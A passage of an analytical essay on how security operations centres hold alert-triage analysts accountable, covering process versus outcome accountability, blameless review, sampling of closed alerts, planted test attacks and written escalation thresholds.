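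Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that people also need to respect whoever they answer to. Many SOCs would fail these conditions, because an analyst usually knows whether the manager is more annoyed by long queues or by missed attacks, and faces the hardest questions after a breach, when the ticket is already closed.

The evidence on self-justification is not entirely settled. Sluga's *Hour of Judgment* notes a failed attempt to replicate the finding that accountability can make people stick with a failing decision.

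Lerner and Tetlock's review favored process accountability, in which people answer for their methods, but a later experiment found that it had both advantages and disadvantages. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* randomly assigned more than 1,000 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those under outcome accountability, who answered for their results, made more accurate forecasts than those under process accountability, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability made people better at sharing what they knew. Combining the two produced more accurate forecasts than process accountability alone and better sharing than outcome accountability alone.

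Forecasters in a tournament eventually learn whether they were right, but analysts seldom do. To get the benefits seen in the tournament, a SOC would first have to check whether ordinary alert closures were correct.

Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, consider the same choice for American intelligence analysts, who also look for rare threats in weak evidence. They warn that process accountability can become a ritual in which analysts work at looking rigorous. Analysts can also game outcome accountability, for example by taking on more easy predictions. Whichever an agency chooses, accountability that doesn't improve analysts' skill or information can only change the mix of misses and false alarms, as moving the escalation threshold does.

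### Twelve analysts explain their verdicts

Process accountability also depends on analysts being able to explain their verdicts. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested this with 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking part of Europe. Each had 30 minutes to judge six real alarms from their SOC with their normal tools and write down the reason for each verdict. They could not use AI or talk to colleagues.

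| Alarm | Researchers' classification | Correct verdicts, out of 12 | Valid explanations, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan by an internal security scanner | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Permitted traffic from software developers | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's control server | Real | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi transmissions | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
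| Quarantined malicious script | Real | 10 | 4 |

The analysts got 60 of 72 verdicts right, or 83%. They gave valid reasons for 22 of those 60, wrong or vague reasons for 35 and no reason for three. (The figures for individual alarms add up to 23 valid explanations, one more than the paper's total.) The other 12 verdicts were wrong or missing, including four in which an analyst called a real threat a false alarm.

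Calling every alert a false alarm would have been right 67% of the time, so the analysts' 83% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Moosmann and colleagues also counted the Windows check as a false alarm, but a footnote describes it as a true alarm because the machine should never have produced that traffic. If it was a true alarm, the analysts got 54 verdicts right, or 75%.

An explanation had to show that the analyst understood the cause of the alarm, or be useful to a colleague. "This is suspicious" did not qualify, and some analysts only copied the alarm's name. Experience did not guarantee a good answer, and one analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasons. The best performers compared several log fields with the database of the organization's computers. Others complained that information was missing, but nearly all of it was in the logs or that database.

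Moosmann and colleagues conclude that intuition guided many of the correct verdicts, but acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason and explained it badly because they had little practice. Most analysts said they needed more time. The study used 12 volunteers from one SOC and six hand-picked alarms, so the percentages could be quite different elsewhere.

Even so, a manager who punished bad explanations in this SOC would have faulted 38 of 60 correct decisions. Some analysts would probably learn to investigate better, and others to write more convincing tickets. Moosmann and colleagues recommend regular exercises in explaining verdicts, which seems sensible to try before penalizing anyone for a bad explanation.

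Their scoring rule, set in advance, counted every explanation attached to a wrong verdict as incorrect. The rule did no harm in the study because they still read those explanations and found none valid. A manager who scored analysts' reasoning this way would still be practicing outcome accountability, since an analyst could never get credit for sound reasoning that led to a wrong closure.

### Blameless review and just culture

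A blameless review examines a mistake on the understanding that the people involved can describe what they did without being punished for it. Someone with no stake in the case usually leads it. The group reconstructs the events in order, asks why each decision seemed reasonable at the time, agrees on changes, and assigns each one to a person. For a wrongly closed alert, the group would need to know what the software displayed, how long the queue was, and what the analyst could have looked up.

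The practice draws on research into industrial and aviation accidents. The psychologist James Reason argued in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) that people report mistakes only if they trust the organization to treat them fairly. What he called a just culture does not excuse everything, and everyone in it knows where acceptable conduct ends. One test is whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same thing in that situation. If so, punishing the individual is unlikely to prevent the next mistake.

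David Marx, an engineer who adapted the idea for hospitals, distinguished between human error, at-risk behavior and recklessness. An error is an unintended slip. At-risk behavior is a shortcut whose danger the person doesn't see or wrongly believes is justified. A reckless person knows that the risk is serious and unjustified and takes it anyway. In his scheme, managers console people who make errors, coach those with risky habits and discipline the reckless.

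Suppose software marks a Cloudflare tunnel as malicious, an analyst closes the alert as student activity, and the tunnel turns out to belong to an attacker. The review might find that the analyst looked up the computer, but outdated address records identified it as a student's laptop. Closing the alert was then an error, and the remedy is to correct the records.

The review might instead find that nobody on the team looks up the owner anymore, since tunnels nearly always belong to students and everyone has a ticket target. This habit is risky, and coaching one analyst would do little to change it while the target remained. The manager would also have to drop the target or have software look up the owner automatically.

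If the analyst saw that the computer was a payroll server, knew the rules required escalation, and closed the ticket anyway to leave early, the conduct was reckless and discipline would be fair. The breach could be equally bad in all three cases.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and the author of *Just Culture* (2007), trusts such categories less and asks who gets to apply them. In this example, the manager who set the ticket target has an obvious reason to describe a team's habit as one analyst's recklessness, so a reviewer from outside the SOC would be more credible.

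Critics object that blameless review weakens responsibility, and the threshold formula shows how it could. If the SOC forgives most wrong closures, so that the normal-day analyst's expected penalty for one falls from 5 to 1, the threshold rises from 16.7% to 50%. An analyst who cared only about penalties would then dismiss even more alerts.

Defenders of just culture reply that reckless analysts would still face discipline, that most analysts want to catch attacks even without the threat of punishment, and that fear mainly leads people to hide mistakes. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A SOC could offer similar protection to analysts who reopen their own tickets, which might expose an attacker while there is still time to act.

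That reply is persuasive about reporting, but it doesn't fully answer the problem with the threshold. A SOC that stops punishing wrong closures also has to remove nearly all the consequences for needless escalations. Otherwise it takes away one of the analyst's reasons not to close a ticket while leaving every reason to close it in place.

Evidence from security teams is mostly opinion. Expel's *How can SOC performance metrics be misleading?* argues that analysts become defensive when managers use metrics against them, and discuss problems more openly when the aim is to learn. It describes a strong analyst whose response times looked poor. Managers investigated and found that the analyst was finding real incidents among low-severity alerts within ten minutes of starting a shift, and that those incidents took a long time to handle. The example supports investigating before judging an analyst,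 but Expel gives no figures on missed attacks.

The survey of German public managers linked learning from errors to fewer defensive decisions, but no published study appears to have compared wrongly closed alerts in SOCs with and without blameless review.

### Re-examining a sample of closed alerts

A review can only cover mistakes that someone has found. A second analyst can reinvestigate a random sample of closed tickets to find wrong closures before a breach exposes them.

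If a share p of closures is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen tickets include at least one wrong closure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p when p is small. The table assumes that each review takes ten minutes and that the reviewer always recognizes a wrong closure.

| Share of closures that are wrong | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding one | Reviewer's time |
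|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 499 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4,993 hours |

A SOC could manage 299 reviews over a few months, but almost 30,000 would take one person nearly three years, just to find a single mistake. If the reviewer recognized only half of the wrong closures, both review counts would double.

A team can miss many attacks even when a review of its closed alerts finds no mistakes. If 299 reviews turn up no wrong closures, the manager can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of closures are wrong. But suppose the team closes 100,000 alerts a year and ten of those are real attacks closed by mistake. A sample of 299 would have about a 3% chance of including any of the ten. If the team caught only ten other attacks that year, it missed half of the attacks that triggered alerts, even though 99.99% of its closures were correct.

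Random samples are poor at measuring how many rare attacks analysts dismiss, but much better at finding common faults in how analysts work. If analysts skip the owner lookup on one ticket in five, a random sample of 14 tickets has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and the manager can correct the habit before an attacker exploits it.

Reviewers can also concentrate on the tickets most likely to be wrong, such as those an analyst closed within seconds or after deleting the software's caveats. If one in 250 closures that override a "malicious" verdict is wrong, reviewing 748 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. But reviewing only overrides would make overriding the software riskier for the analyst than following it, so the sample should also include some closures that followed a "benign" verdict, particularly where the software misses attacks.

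Reviewers should reach their own verdict before seeing the first analyst's, because the analyst's report may be as persuasive as a machine's explanation. A reviewer who knows there has been no breach may also be too ready to agree that an alert was harmless.

Sampling changes the incentives by making wrong closures more likely to be discovered. Suppose the SOC re-examines one closure in 20, always recognizes the wrong ones, and punishes them as severely as those found in other ways. The chance of discovery rises from 5% to almost 10%, and the normal-day threshold falls from 16.7% to about 9%. If the SOC treats mistakes found this way as training material, the threshold will move less, but analysts will have less reason to resent or evade the reviews.

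### Planting attacks with known answers

Because real attacks are rare, a SOC can test analysts by planting simulated attacks in the ordinary alert queue and recording which ones they escalate. If 1 in 10,000 alerts is a real attack, an analyst would have to handle about 200,000 alerts to encounter 20, while a manager could plant 20 in a few months. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags.

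Twenty tests still give only a rough measure of an analyst's catch rate. If an analyst catches 16, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. That is too wide for ranking colleagues, but results pooled across a team could reveal a weakness in handling a particular kind of attack.

Planted alerts also let a SOC discuss a wrong closure that harmed nobody, so the size of a loss can't influence the judgment. Unlike a full attack exercise, they can show how an individual analyst handles an alert on an ordinary shift.

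The tests need careful design because analysts may learn to recognize the artificial alerts. Frequent tests may also make analysts more suspicious of all other alerts, which would increase needless escalations. Someone has to intercept the escalated tests before they waste a client's time. The tests also cover only attacks that the planner thought of, so an analyst who catches every familiar phishing email could still miss a new technique.

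If analysts lose a bonus for failing a test, they will try to spot the tests. Managers could avoid much of this by using team results to decide what to teach and keeping individual results for private coaching.

### Thresholds, reasons and error rates in writing

An analyst who closes an alert with a 0.3% risk is making the right decision under the organization's 0.4% threshold, but may have trouble proving after a breach that anyone agreed to that threshold. Management could approve the threshold in writing. Tetlock and Mellers similarly recommend that managers at intelligence agencies tell analysts how many false alarms they will accept to avoid one miss.

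A written escalation threshold reduces the penalty analysts face for wrongly closing an alert below it or needlessly escalating one above it. The manager who approved the policy becomes responsible for those foreseeable errors. Since analysts can't tell a 0.3% risk from a 0.4% risk by reading a ticket, the manager would have to turn the number into rules. For example, analysts might have to escalate any unexplained tunnel from a server, but close a tunnel from a student's laptop once they have confirmed the owner.

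Managers can also use such rules to protect themselves. Nobody in a busy SOC could follow a rule like "Escalate anything suspicious", so an analyst would breach policy with every wrong closure. The fines against Interserve and Capita give companies another reason to keep their rules vague. A useful policy states how many escalations it is likely to produce and who will handle them.

Recording the reason for an override reduces the extra penalty for contradicting the software if reviewers give credit for good reasons. The analyst who wrote "owner confirmed, student laptop" can defend the decision if the records later turn out to be wrong. Jurors were similarly more lenient toward radiologists who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

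If only overrides require a written reason, following the software becomes the easier choice. Asking for a short reason whether analysts follow or override the verdict would avoid this, but the reasons may still become a formality. Some analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study pasted the SIEM's own output into the explanation box, which would satisfy a mandatory field without helping a reviewer. Asking which fact the analyst checked, and where, would make an empty answer easier to spot.

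Publishing the software's error rates can help both the analyst and whoever later judges the decision. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people used AI advisors to help detect lies in game show transcripts. Those who relied on a poor advisor without knowing its quality did worse than they would have alone, and their performance recovered once they learned how accurate it was. Vicente and Matute (2026) found that warning people about the risk of AI error made them less likely to acquire the AI's biases.

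Disclosing a tool's accuracy doesn't guarantee that people will catch a particular error. The analysts in Bono's phishing trial knew roughly how accurate the agent's verdicts were, and that may have encouraged them to follow the wrong ones.

Mock jurors blamed radiologists less when they knew the AI's error rate, so disclosing that rate may reduce the penalty analysts face for following a wrong verdict or overriding a right one. For a SOC, the disclosed figures should include the share of real attacks the software misses, measured on that organization's own alerts. A banner that reads "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help the analyst decide which verdicts to check, but after a breach the employer could cite it as proof that the analyst had been warned.
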